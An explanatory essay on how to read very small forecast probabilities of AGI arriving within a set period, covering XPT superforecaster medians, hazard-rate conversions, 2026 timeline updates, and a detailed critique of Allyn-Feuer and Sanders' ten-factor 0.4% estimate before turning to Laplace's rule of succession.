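# Very small probabilities that AGI arrives within a set period, and their effect on expected-value decisions

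## What a small probability of AGI within a set period says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work a person can do. People disagree about the exact definition and about when such a system will exist, so forecasters give probabilities that AGI will arrive within a set period. Some of these probabilities are very small. In 2022, a group of superforecasters, who had forecast accurately in earlier tournaments, mostly on short-range questions, gave a median of 1% for AGI by 2030. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders calculated 0.4% for a demanding kind of AGI by 2043, and others have given probabilities as low as one in a million. Anyone deciding whether to pay for precautions against AGI, or whether to start a long project that AGI might make worthless, needs to know what accepting such a small probability implies.

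The one-in-a-million figure comes from a small dispute in 2015 over an interactive calculator on the website of the Global Priorities Project, a research group. The calculator's makers explained in a forum post, *how much does work in ai safety help the world*, that they wanted to estimate roughly the chance that one person joining the AI safety research community would avert an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a loss of comparable size and permanence). Users chose one of the inputs from a drop-down menu that ran from 90% down to 0.01%, and some people thought even 0.01% was far too high. Scott Alexander described the episode on his blog Slate Star Codex and quoted a commenter who was indignant about the 0.01% and put the probability of human-level AI this century at "very very low, maybe 1 in a million or less".

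The menu concerned the danger from AI, but the commenter replied with a probability that AI would arrive. By Alexander's account, the menu was about dangerous superintelligences within a century. A user who replied to the makers' forum post quoted the wording as "the total existential risk associated with developing highly capable AI systems". The commenter's reply is still relevant, because a catastrophe from AI cannot be more likely than the arrival of that AI. But someone who thought human-level AI nearly certain and nearly harmless would have wanted the same missing menu option, despite disagreeing with him about whether AI would arrive.

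### Arrival, catastrophe and influence

Three probabilities run together in arguments of this kind. They multiply:

P(the action averts a catastrophe) = P(AGI arrives in the window) × P(catastrophe, given that AGI arrives) × P(the action prevents it, given that it would otherwise happen)

The last two are conditional probabilities, the chances of one event assuming another has happened, and it is easy to lose track of the assumption. Alexander used a 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in which highly cited AI researchers gave more than 70% for human-level AI within a century, 50% for superintelligence given human-level AI, and 10% for existential catastrophe given human-level AI. He multiplied all three and got "a couple percent" (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.1 is 3.5%). But the 10%, as he reports it, is conditional only on human-level AI, so the 50% doesn't belong in the product, and the overall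 risk of catastrophe is 7% (0.7 × 0.1).

The makers of the calculator cared most about the chance that the action helps. They had the user estimate the total risk, then the share of bad scenarios that doubling the safety community would avert, then the size of that community. To illustrate, suppose the risk is 0.01%, the lowest option on the menu, and doubling the community adds a thousand researchers who contribute equally and together avert a tenth of the bad scenarios. Each researcher then has a one in 100 million chance of averting the catastrophe. If the risk is one in a million, that chance falls to one in 10 billion.

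The makers' post uses one in 10 billion as its yardstick. They reasoned that fewer than 10 billion people are alive and that together those people have a good deal of influence over the future, so somebody whose chance of success in AI safety looks much worse than one in 10 billion can probably use their share of that influence better elsewhere. With these inputs, the commenter's complaint about the menu was fair, because the options he found missing cover the range in which the recommendation could change. The makers expected the tool's answers to be right only to within a few orders of magnitude.

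It is harder to forecast whether an action would help than to make a plain conditional forecast, because the first requires judging cause and effect. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, on Alexander's later blog Astral Codex Ten, separates the two. A conditional forecast estimates how likely an outcome is if some event happens, while a decision-maker wants to know whether the event would cause the outcome. For example, governments might spend heavily on AI safety mainly when AI already looks dangerous. Catastrophe could then be more likely given high spending than given low spending, even if all the spending helped.

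The expected value of a decision is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A precaution might cost $1 million and, if it works, save $500 million should AGI arrive within the set period. If the probability of arrival is 1% and the precaution is certain to work, the expected saving is $5 million. If the precaution has only a 10% chance of working, the expected saving falls to $500,000, half its cost. The 1% probability of arrival is therefore not enough to determine whether the precaution is worth taking.

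A well-calibrated forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so if they assign 1% to each of a hundred unrelated events, about one should occur. If AGI arrived in 2029, that would count against a forecaster who had given it a 1% chance by 2030, but it would not prove the forecast wrong. Some small probabilities are lower bounds rather than best estimates. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* quoted what Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropic grant-maker, wrote in 2016 about the probability of transformative AI within 20 years: "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". The 1% is a lower bound that he thought would survive most objections, so repeating it as his forecast understates his view at least tenfold.

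### How the length of the window matters

The best-documented small probability for the arrival of AGI comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. The organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts among the participants. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reverses these figures. Participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with incentives for accurate predictions and for written reasons that improved other people's predictions. One question directly about AGI was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm, by a given year, that AGI exists. Only around 30 superforecasters and 15 experts answered it.

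The table gives the medians that Hadshar reports and the yearly hazard rates that follow from them. A hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before.

| Group | Number answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Hazard to 2030 | Hazard 2030–2050 | Hazard 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1.0% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 0.13% | 1.1% | 2.3% |
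| All experts | 12–15 | 3.0% | 45.5% | 85.0% | 0.38% | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| AI experts only | 5 | 9.0% | 46.0% | 87.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% | 2.8% |

To get from a window to a hazard, assume that the hazard h stays constant over the n years of the window. If P is the chance of arrival within the window, the chance of getting through all n years without AGI is

1 − P = (1 − h)^n, so h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

The superforecasters put the probability P that AGI arrives in the first eight years of their forecast at 1.0%, which gives a yearly hazard h of 0.13%. Between 2030 and 2050, their probability that AGI has not arrived falls from 99.0% to 79.5%. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 0.803, whose twentieth root is 0.989, so the yearly hazard is 1.1%. The same steps give 2.3% for the second half of the century.

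The superforecasters who gave a 1% probability of AGI by 2030 also gave 74.8% by 2100, and the two figures are consistent. The short window explains part of the gap. If the chance of AGI arriving in a given year, provided it had not already arrived, were constant at about 1.8%, the probability would be 13% by 2030 and 74.8% by 2100. The superforecasters' figure for 2030 is a thirteenth of that because they thought AGI much less likely in any one year of the 2020s than in a typical later year. If they had expected the yearly chance to stay at its 2020s level, their figure for 2100 would have been about 9%.

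The groups also disagreed most about the shorter window. The five AI experts gave nine times the superforecasters' probability for 2030, but only about twelve percentage points more for 2100. With only five experts, the exact ratio shouldn't be given much weight. The 2015 commenter's estimate of one in a million covered the rest of the century, so a short window can't explain why it was so low. Over 85 years, it averages about one in 85 million a year.

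These hazards describe the medians and may not match any one forecaster's opinion. Suppose one forecaster gives figures of 0.5%, 20% and 40% for 2030, 2050 and 2100, a second gives 1%, 60% and 75%, and a third gives 5%, 10% and 90%. The medians are 1%, 20% and 75%, close to the superforecasters' row in the table, but none of the three forecasters gave that set of figures. In the XPT, the number of people who answered also varied from date to date.

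Medians also don't show how widely capable forecasters can disagree. In January 2023, three months after the XPT closed, Samotsvety, a team with an excellent forecasting record, gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, about thirty times the superforecasters' figure. ChatGPT had come out between the two forecasts, and Samotsvety's members had engaged much more closely with AI than the superforecasters had. They were also forecasting a different event, the arrival of a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test, in which a questioner tries to expose the machine, against a strong human with access to experts.

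### How the definition moves the number

The XPT allows a closer look at definitions because its organisers surveyed participants again between November 2022 and February 2023, this time without incentives for accuracy or discussion among participants. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or a comparably profound transformation by AI. The 78 superforecasters gave a median probability of 13% for AGI by 2070. The hazards in the table imply a median of roughly 50% by the same year for the Bostrom question. The two groups of respondents were not identical, but that is unlikely to explain so wide a gap, and the release of ChatGPT during the survey period should, if anything, have raised the later answers. Most likely, the superforecasters thought Bostrom would affirm AGI long before machines could fully replace human workers.

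The same group of 78 gave a 3.8% probability of transformative AI by 2070. The survey defined transformative AI by its economic effect, as a year in which world output exceeds its previous record by more than 15%. An AI system could be as able as any professional and still not produce this growth if regulation, a hardware shortage or slow adoption held the economy back. Experts gave 25% for AGI and 16% for transformative AI by the same date, so they thought AGI was more likely to be followed by this growth than superforecasters did.

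The survey also had a question about growth above 15% by 2100, and the superforecasters' median answer was 3%, lower than their 3.8% for 2070. The period to 2100 includes the period to 2070, so if the same 78 people answered both questions and each was consistent, the median for 2100 could not have been lower. The experts' median was also lower for 2100, at 10% compared with 16% for 2070. The wording of the questions seems to have affected the answers more than the extra thirty years did, which is a reason not to read much into the difference between 3% and 4%.

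AI researchers behave in a similar way. AI Impacts, a research project that has polled the field since 2016, surveyed 1,580 researchers in its latest round, in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but did not reach 50% for the automation of every occupation until 2098. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, discusses the same gap in an earlier round and notes that occupations are just bundles of tasks. The researchers who ran the survey do not claim to know the reason for the gap, but some respondents may have imagined jobs, such as the priesthood, that people will keep for themselves whatever machines can do.

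Some forecasts include no definition of AGI. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the list of predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027". Lee pointed out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026) that Benaich did not write down what would count as AGI.

### Estimates in late 2026

The most cautious of the large current forecasts comes from a panel of experts and superforecasters that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. In these surveys, AGI means a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the survey of April and May 2026, in which the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before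 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

News reports tend to shorten this to "experts expect AGI by 2050", which leaves out the condition. Multiplying the conditional 50% by 2050 and 25% by 2039 by the 80% gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 20% chance by 2039. These products are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions. Even so, superforecasters' estimates have risen considerably since the XPT, from 20.5% by 2050 to about 40% by 2047, and the newer definition of AGI looks at least as strict as the XPT's, which relied on Bostrom's judgment.

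Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, expect AGI sooner. 80,000 Hours reports that in February 2026 they gave, on average, a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. The 25% corresponds to a hazard of between 7% and 9% a year, depending on whether "by 2029" means the start or the end of that year. Either figure is more than fifty times the XPT superforecasters' hazard for the 2020s. The Metaculus definition includes robotic skills, which probably makes the predicted date later, but it doesn't require the ability to carry out long projects or do original science, which probably makes the date earlier. The people who choose to answer also seem unusually keen on AI.

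The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, is at the fast end of the forecasts. At the start of 2026, its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median forecast of late 2029 for an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved this to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines.

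On 5 November, the research group METR estimated that AI development at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical pace, mostly because of help from AI. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly a system that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% probability that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Eli Lifland's own median for the Superhuman AI Researcher had previously been about 2030.

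These forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. The evidence behind them is hard for outsiders to assess. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data from METR's report as proprietary. Zvi, who took the report seriously, put the probability of the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, and worried that some people were now treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

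Sceptics of near-term AGI mostly don't give probabilities. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally that systems handle much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends predict, and that the gap is widening. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, wrote in November 2025 that AGI would not arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. This suggests a probability near zero, but Marcus gave no figure. His phrase "some very small probability" referred to the chance that events would go exactly as *AI 2027* describes, which must be lower than the chance of AGI arriving by any route.

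None of these people publishes a figure of 1% or less for AGI in the next few years. The superforecasters' 1.0% by 2030 dates from October 2022, and the comparable panel no longer gives figures that low. But mainstream opinion still implies a figure of that size over a short enough period. The experts' 20% by 2039 is equivalent to about 1.7% a year if the hazard is constant, and to less than that for 2027 if the hazard rises with time, as it did in the superforecasters' medians. An expert with the panel's median views could give AGI a 1% chance of arriving in 2027 and an 80% chance of arriving by the end of the century.

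## Multiplying the steps that AGI would require

Most of the forecasters above gave a number and some reasons for it, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) also showed how they calculated theirs. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, they listed ten things that would have to go right, estimated the chance of each one assuming the earlier ones had gone right, and multiplied the ten chances together to get 0.4%.

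The paper was an entry in an essay contest on AI run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The judges had already disclosed that their own probabilities of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%, so the paper's estimate implied that even the most sceptical judge's probability was 25 times too high.

Sanders, a research engineer at OpenAI, had a doctorate in the physics of transistors, and Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK. Neither thought AI was overrated, and both expected stunning progress by 2043. Their method gave a 41% probability of the same event by 2100. When a reader asked about 2053, Sanders guessed 3%. He therefore thought the event more than six times as likely in the ten years after 2043 as in the twenty years before it.

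The low figure depends partly on a demanding definition. The contest defined AGI as something like AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean systems already in large-scale use by 1 January 2043, and they called it transformative AGI. They set human cost at $25 an hour, which had to cover the AI's computing, a share of its training and a robot body if the job needed one. An AI that was as intelligent as any person, wrote best-selling books and advised governments would not count if it cost too much for general use.

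### The ten factors

The running product in the table is the probability that every step down to that row succeeds.

| Step | Probability | Running product | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% | Progress was fast, but nobody knew how to do it |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% | 24% | People learn many skills over years, one attempt after another |
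| Running cost below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% | Computing on the scale of a brain cost up to 100,000 times too much |
| Cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% | Robots were much worse than human bodies, but improving |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% | 1.1% | Easy if AGI needs little computing, nearly impossible if it needs a great deal |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.74% | Governments would probably act once jobs and security looked threatened |
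| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 0.67% | Advanced AI might warn people to slow down |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% | China might invade Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.42% | Better biotechnology makes engineered pandemics easier |
| No derailment by depression | 95% | 0.40% | A 10% chance of a depression, with a 50% chance that it delays AGI past 2043 |

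For the algorithms step, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders looked at easier problems where progress had been disappointing. Biologists had mapped every connection among the 302 neurons of a small worm, yet after a decade of work the OpenWorm project could not get a simulated worm to crawl or eat. They also collected 31 predictions about self-driving cars, the earliest from 1940, and judged that 27 had already proved too optimistic. They concluded that researchers were missing something fundamental. In the online discussion of the paper, one critic objected that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also thought existing computers were far too weak to match a brain. If so, weak computers alone could explain the failures, which would then be poor evidence that the algorithms were missing.

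The estimate for faster learning is 40% because some practice has to happen in sequence. An AI chef that bakes a hundred soufflés, improving its technique after each one, can't finish sooner than a human chef. If AGI learned as people do and appeared shortly before 2043, it would need another 20 to 30 years to become a chemist or a lawyer. The paper describes three possible ways round this: realistic simulations, huge collections of recordings of people at work, and many copies of an AI that practise at the same time and pool what they learn.

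Critics thought 40% was much too low for this step. They noted that AlphaGo Zero had learned the board game Go from scratch to a superhuman level in three days, and that running many copies of a program in parallel was already normal. Sanders answered that Go is easy to simulate and score, whereas nobody can simulate the work of a swimming instructor, whose mistakes can also cause serious harm. But he was open to a higher figure, and said his co-author was more pessimistic about this step than he was.

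The number of robots needed was a bigger problem than their price. If $10 of the $25 an hour goes on the robot and it lasts 20,000 hours, it can cost up to $200,000. Boston Dynamics was selling a smaller robot for $75,000, and Tesla hoped to sell a humanoid one for $20,000. But if robots did 800 billion hours of work a year, factories would have to make about 40 million of them annually. Readers who think robots are unnecessary can replace the paper's 60% for this step with 100%, which raises the final answer to 0.67%.

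They estimated a 46% chance that industry could supply enough chips and electricity for AGI. AGI might need anything from fewer than 100,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips) to more than a billion, and they treated seven order sizes as equally likely. They put the probability that industry could make enough wafers at 99% for the smallest order and 2% for the largest. For each size, they multiplied this probability by the probability that industry could build enough power stations, then averaged the seven results.

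The last five factors are derailments, which would make AGI miss the deadline but might not prevent it from coming later. For war, the authors gave a 40% chance of a severe conflict by 2042, mostly because of Taiwan, and a 75% chance that such a conflict would delay AGI past the deadline, which makes a 30% chance of derailment. Even a delay of a few years could be enough, because the authors thought that if transformative AGI came by 2043 at all, it would probably come in the last five years.

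### How the running cost came to 16%

The running cost is the smallest of the ten factors. To estimate it, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders began with the computing power of a human brain, measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOPS). Ajeya Cotra had estimated this at about 10^15 FLOPS in an earlier report. A brain has about 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each fires about once a second. She counted each firing as one operation. In some calculations she used 10^16 FLOPS to be safe.

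According to the paper, Cotra's estimate is about 100,000 times too low. The paper adds a factor of 1,000 for the complexity of real neurons, because one group of researchers needed a network of about 1,000 artificial neurons to reproduce the behaviour of a single real one. It adds another factor of 100 because a neuron can fire about 100 times a second and, the paper argues, performs computation even when it doesn't fire. The result is between 10^20 and 10^21 FLOPS, near the top of the range of 10^15 to 10^21 that Joseph Carlsmith gave in another report.

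In 2023, an H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip, delivered about 10^15 useful FLOPS at an optimistic price of $2.50 an hour. Matching a brain would have taken between 100,000 and a million of these chips, costing $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. That cost had to fall by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000 to reach $25 an hour.

Better chips alone were very unlikely to achieve this. The computing power that a dollar buys had been growing by about 27% a year, or nearly 40-fold over 15 years. The authors counted only 15 years of growth because they reserved the last five years of the window for manufacturing. Electricity was a harder problem, because a million H100s would use about $100,000 worth an hour and physical limits on transistors rule out most of the savings required. The authors gave only about a 0.3% chance that a new technology would replace the transistor in time. They were at least 99% sure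 that if AGI did become this cheap by 2043, it would be because it needed far less computing than a brain.

They had little idea how much computing power AGI would need, so they gave a 10% chance to each of ten possibilities, from a hundred-thousandth of a brain or less to 100,000 brains or more. They gave hardware a 2% chance of no improvement, 50% of a tenfold gain, 40% of a 100-fold gain, 6% of a 1,000-fold gain and 2% of a 10,000-fold gain or more. The table shows how these probabilities combine.

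| Computing that AGI needs (FLOPS) | Probability | Hardware gain that brings the cost below $25 | Probability of that gain | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 or less | 10% | Little or none | About 100% | 10% |
| 10^17 | 10% | More than 10-fold | 48% | 4.8% |
| 10^18 | 10% | More than 100-fold | 8% | 0.8% |
| 10^19 | 10% | More than 1,000-fold | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10^20 or more | 60% | More than 10,000-fold | About 0% | About 0% |

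The contributions add up to about 16%. This total excludes cases in which the cost is exactly $25, such as an AGI that needs 10^17 FLOPS on hardware ten times better than in 2023. Those cases have a combined probability of 9.8%, so counting them as successes would raise the total to about 26%. The total therefore depends heavily on how cases exactly at $25 are counted, although counting them would raise the final answer only from 0.4% to 0.65%.

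Critics mostly attacked the brain estimate. One pointed out that the computers in self-driving cars ran at about 10^14 FLOPS. If driving takes even 1% of a brain, the paper's figures imply that it needs at least 10^18 FLOPS, 10,000 times what the cars had, so they should have been hopeless at driving. Sanders called this an excellent argument and admitted he was reluctant to accept it. He replied that the cars still coped badly with crowded car parks, heavy snow and unmapped routes, and that handling those well might take far more computing.

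The argument about brains affects the final answer less than its length suggests. Sanders said he could easily be persuaded to lower the brain estimate somewhat, and that lowering it by a factor of 10 to 100 would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16% for running costs. Even at 36%, the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 would be only 0.9%.

### How far the answer moves

No single factor accounts for the 0.4%. If the running cost were certain to fall below $25 an hour, the estimate would be 2.5%. Making faster learning certain as well would raise it to 6.2%, and adding certainty about algorithms would raise it to 10.4%. Someone who accepts the other seven figures therefore has to treat all three steps as certain to reach the bottom of the judges' range.

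Small changes to every factor also add up. The geometric mean of the ten factors, the single probability that gives the same product when multiplied by itself ten times, is about 58%:

0.58^10 ≈ 0.4%, 0.63^10 ≈ 1%, 0.79^10 ≈ 10%, 0.92^10 ≈ 45%.

An average of 63% would make the paper's title false, and it would be hard to show that 58% is right and 63% is wrong for events like these. The judges' range corresponds to averages of 79% to 92%, which is a real disagreement about how difficult the steps are. Adding ten percentage points to every factor, with a ceiling of 100%, gives 2.3%, nearly six times the paper's estimate.

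A rival entry in the same contest averaged existing forecasts and got a much higher figure. It took probabilities from four earlier reports by other people, adjusted them linearly to fit a 2043 deadline, and calculated a weighted average of 24.8%. It then allowed for obstacles such as the world's supply of cheap human labour, which weakens the incentive to automate, and reached a median of about 14%, with a range of 7% to 21%. Its definition was easier to satisfy, since lasting world economic growth of 6% a year was enough. The weights and allowances were matters of judgement, so this method was no more objective than multiplying ten factors. But it has no built-in tendency to give a lower answer as the forecaster adds requirements.

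### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for a way of making almost anything look improbable. The forecaster lists many stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a moderate probability and multiplies. The result can be much too low for three reasons. The forecaster may fail to assume, at each stage, that the earlier ones succeeded. Some routes to the outcome may skip some of the stages. And people are reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 100%, even when it is warranted. If ten stages each have a true probability of 99% and the forecaster gives each one 95%, the product falls from about 90% to about 60%.

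Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They thought theirs was still fair, because its steps were general enough to cover many routes to AGI and its probabilities were conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. None of the ten factors allows for the possibility that the framework itself is wrong.

One participant in the discussion defended the method, noting that businesses often estimate what share of website visitors will click on an offer, what share of those will sign up, and what share of those will pay, and that this works better than guessing the final figure. But a business can usually base each estimate on thousands of past customers, while nobody has seen even one technology go through these ten steps. The same participant wanted more examples of forecasts made this way, successful or not,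 before deciding whether the method usually gives answers that are too low. The few examples offered were not enough to tell.

The most serious objection was that several of the steps aren't separate requirements. One critic compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average. Each quantity has a 50% chance of being above its own average, and multiplying gives 3%. The true answer is 50%, and multiplying fails because one very high value can make up for several low ones. Likewise, a very efficient algorithm makes up for expensive chips, and a very capable AI can make up for clumsy robots.

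Sanders replied that the paper deals with this by using conditional probabilities. His reply is only partly convincing, because conditional probabilities account for steps that tend to succeed or fail together but don't correct for including an unnecessary step. The paper does let algorithms and hardware compensate for each other within the running-cost factor, where it combines the two ranges before comparing the result with $25. It doesn't do the same for the quality of the AI and the quality of the robots, for example.

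Some readers rejected the $25-an-hour and robot requirements. The contest's organisers had said that their real concern was the threat advanced AI poses to human existence, and an AI that cost $10,000 an hour and had no body could still be dangerous. Removing the running-cost and robot factors raises the estimate from 0.4% to about 4%, and removing chips and electricity as well raises it to 9%. People deciding whether to pay for precautions against dangerous AI should therefore be careful about using the 0.4% estimate, because most of the gap between it and the judges' range comes from requirements that a dangerous AI might not have to meet.

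Another critic noticed that the list includes events that could slow AGI down but none that could speed it up. He proposed three: an international race to build AGI, an expensive AGI that makes key scientific discoveries, and an economic boom that greatly increases spending on AI. If each has a 5% chance of putting the world back on course for AGI by 2043, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95^3, or 14%, and the final answer rises from 0.4% to about 14%. Even a 1% chance for each gives more than 3%. Sanders conceded that the paper had assigned no probability to such scenarios, that including them gives much higher numbers, and that doing so was very reasonable.

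The critic's 5% may be too high. On the paper's figures, most worlds that miss the deadline miss it by many years, so an event would have to speed up progress enormously for them to meet it, whereas a short delay is enough to make a world miss the deadline if it was only just on course. The critic acknowledged this. But the 1% version is hard to dismiss, and it is enough to make the paper's headline claim of less than 1% wrong.

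### Shared causes

When steps depend on the same underlying conditions, the chance that they all succeed can be much higher than the product of their individual probabilities. If ten steps are independent and each has a 58% chance of success, all ten succeed 0.4% of the time.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the world is favourable to AGI, perhaps because AI turns out to be very good at research, and that each step then has a 90% chance. Otherwise each has a 50% chance. Any one step, taken alone, still has a 58% chance (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50%). But the chance that all ten succeed is

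0.2 × 0.9^10 + 0.8 × 0.5^10 = 7.0% + 0.1% ≈ 7%.

This is about 16 times the figure for independent steps, and nearly all of it comes from the favourable world.

The paper presents its figures as already conditional, which in principle solves the problem completely. The probability that ten things all happen equals the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on, however closely the ten are connected. The forecaster in the example goes wrong only by using 58% for every step. Under this rule, the forecaster would give 58% for the first step, 62% for the second and 68% for the third, rising to 89% by the tenth, because each success makes it more likely that the world is favourable. The product would then be 7%, which is correct.

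Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave some evidence that they had followed the rule. They said their probability of enough chips and electricity would have been much lower than 46% if they hadn't assumed success in the earlier steps. They also lowered their probabilities for some later steps, since a country close to building AGI would alarm its rivals and its own workers, making war and regulation more likely.

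Critics found places where the estimates did not seem to account fully for success in the other steps. Much of the risk from war comes from Taiwan's dominance in advanced chips, but Taiwan would probably matter less if chip production had already expanded enormously. Sanders called this a great criticism and said that the estimate may have been too closely tied to where chips were made at the time. On regulation, a critic argued that strict rules would also have slowed down algorithms and chips, so success in those steps is a sign that governments had not imposed strict rules. The paper's point that success would provoke governments is also valid. These two effects work in opposite directions, and it isn't obvious which is larger.

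The 46% probability for chips and electricity also looks too low when compared with the running-cost table. Nearly two-thirds of the 16% comes from cases in which AGI needs 10^16 FLOPS or less. By the paper's own estimates, doing a tenth of the world's work with such AGIs would take roughly 300,000 wafers if chips become 100 times better, or 3 million if they become ten times better. Yet the chips step gives three chances in seven that AGI will need 100 million wafers or more. Training might explain some of this gap, since the paper's estimates of its cost differ by a factor of 100,000. If a million wafers were enough for everything, the probability for this step would rise to 86%, and the final answer would be about 0.75%.

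None of these corrections alone raises the probability to 10%, but they can be combined. Counting costs of exactly $25 as successes and using 86% for chips and electricity gives 1.2%. Dropping the requirement for robots raises that to 2%, and adding a 1% chance for each of the three accelerating events raises it to about 5%. A reader could therefore accept most of the paper's reasoning and still reach more than ten times its answer. To get a much higher probability, the reader would have to disagree with the paper's estimates for algorithms, learning or the computing power of the brain.

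### The steps in late 2026

Sanders and one of his critics agreed that they disagreed most about how much AI would speed up its own development. Sanders imagined AI doing half the work at OpenAI, so that the company's employees, then about 400, could do the work of 800. He thought this would be useful but not path-breaking, because they would still have a limited number of chips for their experiments. METR's estimate that AI development at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace is close to what he imagined.

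But a doubling that begins in 2026 could matter a good deal for a 2043 deadline. If it lasted, the remaining 16 years would bring 32 years of progress at the old pace, as if the deadline had moved to about 2059. Sanders had guessed 3% for 2053, so on his view the chance by 2043 would now be above 3%. This rough calculation overstates the change because one company writing software faster does not speed up the building of robots or power stations. It may also understate the change, since the pace could keep rising.

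Lifland and colleagues forecast a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, which is a greater challenge to the paper. If that happened and the AI was cheap to run, the algorithms step would be almost complete, and so would most of the learning step. With algorithms, learning and running cost all at 100%, the other seven factors still multiply to only 10%. However, those seven would have to rise too. Sanders accepted in 2023 that if AGI proved easy and came early, wars and other shocks would be much less likely to delay it past the deadline. Naam's evidence about AI in real work is a reason to doubt that those first three steps are so close to completion.

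Progress in software is weaker evidence about the physical steps, for which the paper's own quantities are a better guide. The paper suggests that AGI might require about 40 million robots a year. It gives only a 50% chance that AI could obtain 2 million advanced wafers a year, roughly the world's entire output in 2022. These figures are easier to check against industrial output than a probability of 60% or 46%.

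In 2023, Sanders also described how progress in self-driving cars by 2030 would affect his view of the chance of AGI by 2043. Self-driving taxis operating across the United States but still rare elsewhere would fit his existing view. He would think AGI less likely if the cars still struggled with crowded car parks, and much more likely if they could quickly learn the signs and rules of new countries and spread around the world.

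## Estimates from past failures and from market prices

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had to judge how likely each of ten steps was, and several were far outside anyone's experience. A forecaster can avoid those judgements by treating AGI as a goal that researchers have pursued and missed every year since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field of AI. The forecaster then only has to estimate how likely the next attempt is to succeed after so many failures.

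### Laplace's rule of succession

Every past attempt to build AGI has failed, but that doesn't mean the probability of success is zero. Pierre-Simon Laplace faced the same problem when he asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen on each of the last N days. Someone who has seen only three sunrises shouldn't be 100% sure of a fourth. Laplace assumed that the sun has the same unknown probability of rising each day and that, before any observations, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After N sunrises in a row, the probability of another is then (N + 1)/(N + 2). Adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without, and taking the share of days with a sunrise gives the same answer.

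For something that has never happened, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) on the next attempt after n failures. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) applied the rule to AGI. With 64 years counted as failures by the end of 2020, the rule gave a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in 2021 and about a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

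Davidson thought this estimate much too high. Laplace's starting assumption implies a 50% chance that the first year of AI research would produce AGI, although ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed in their first year. It implies a 91% chance of success within ten years. The answer also changes with the unit of time. The ten-year chance falls to 83% if each attempt lasts two years and rises to 99% if each lasts a month.

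### The formula for an event that has never happened

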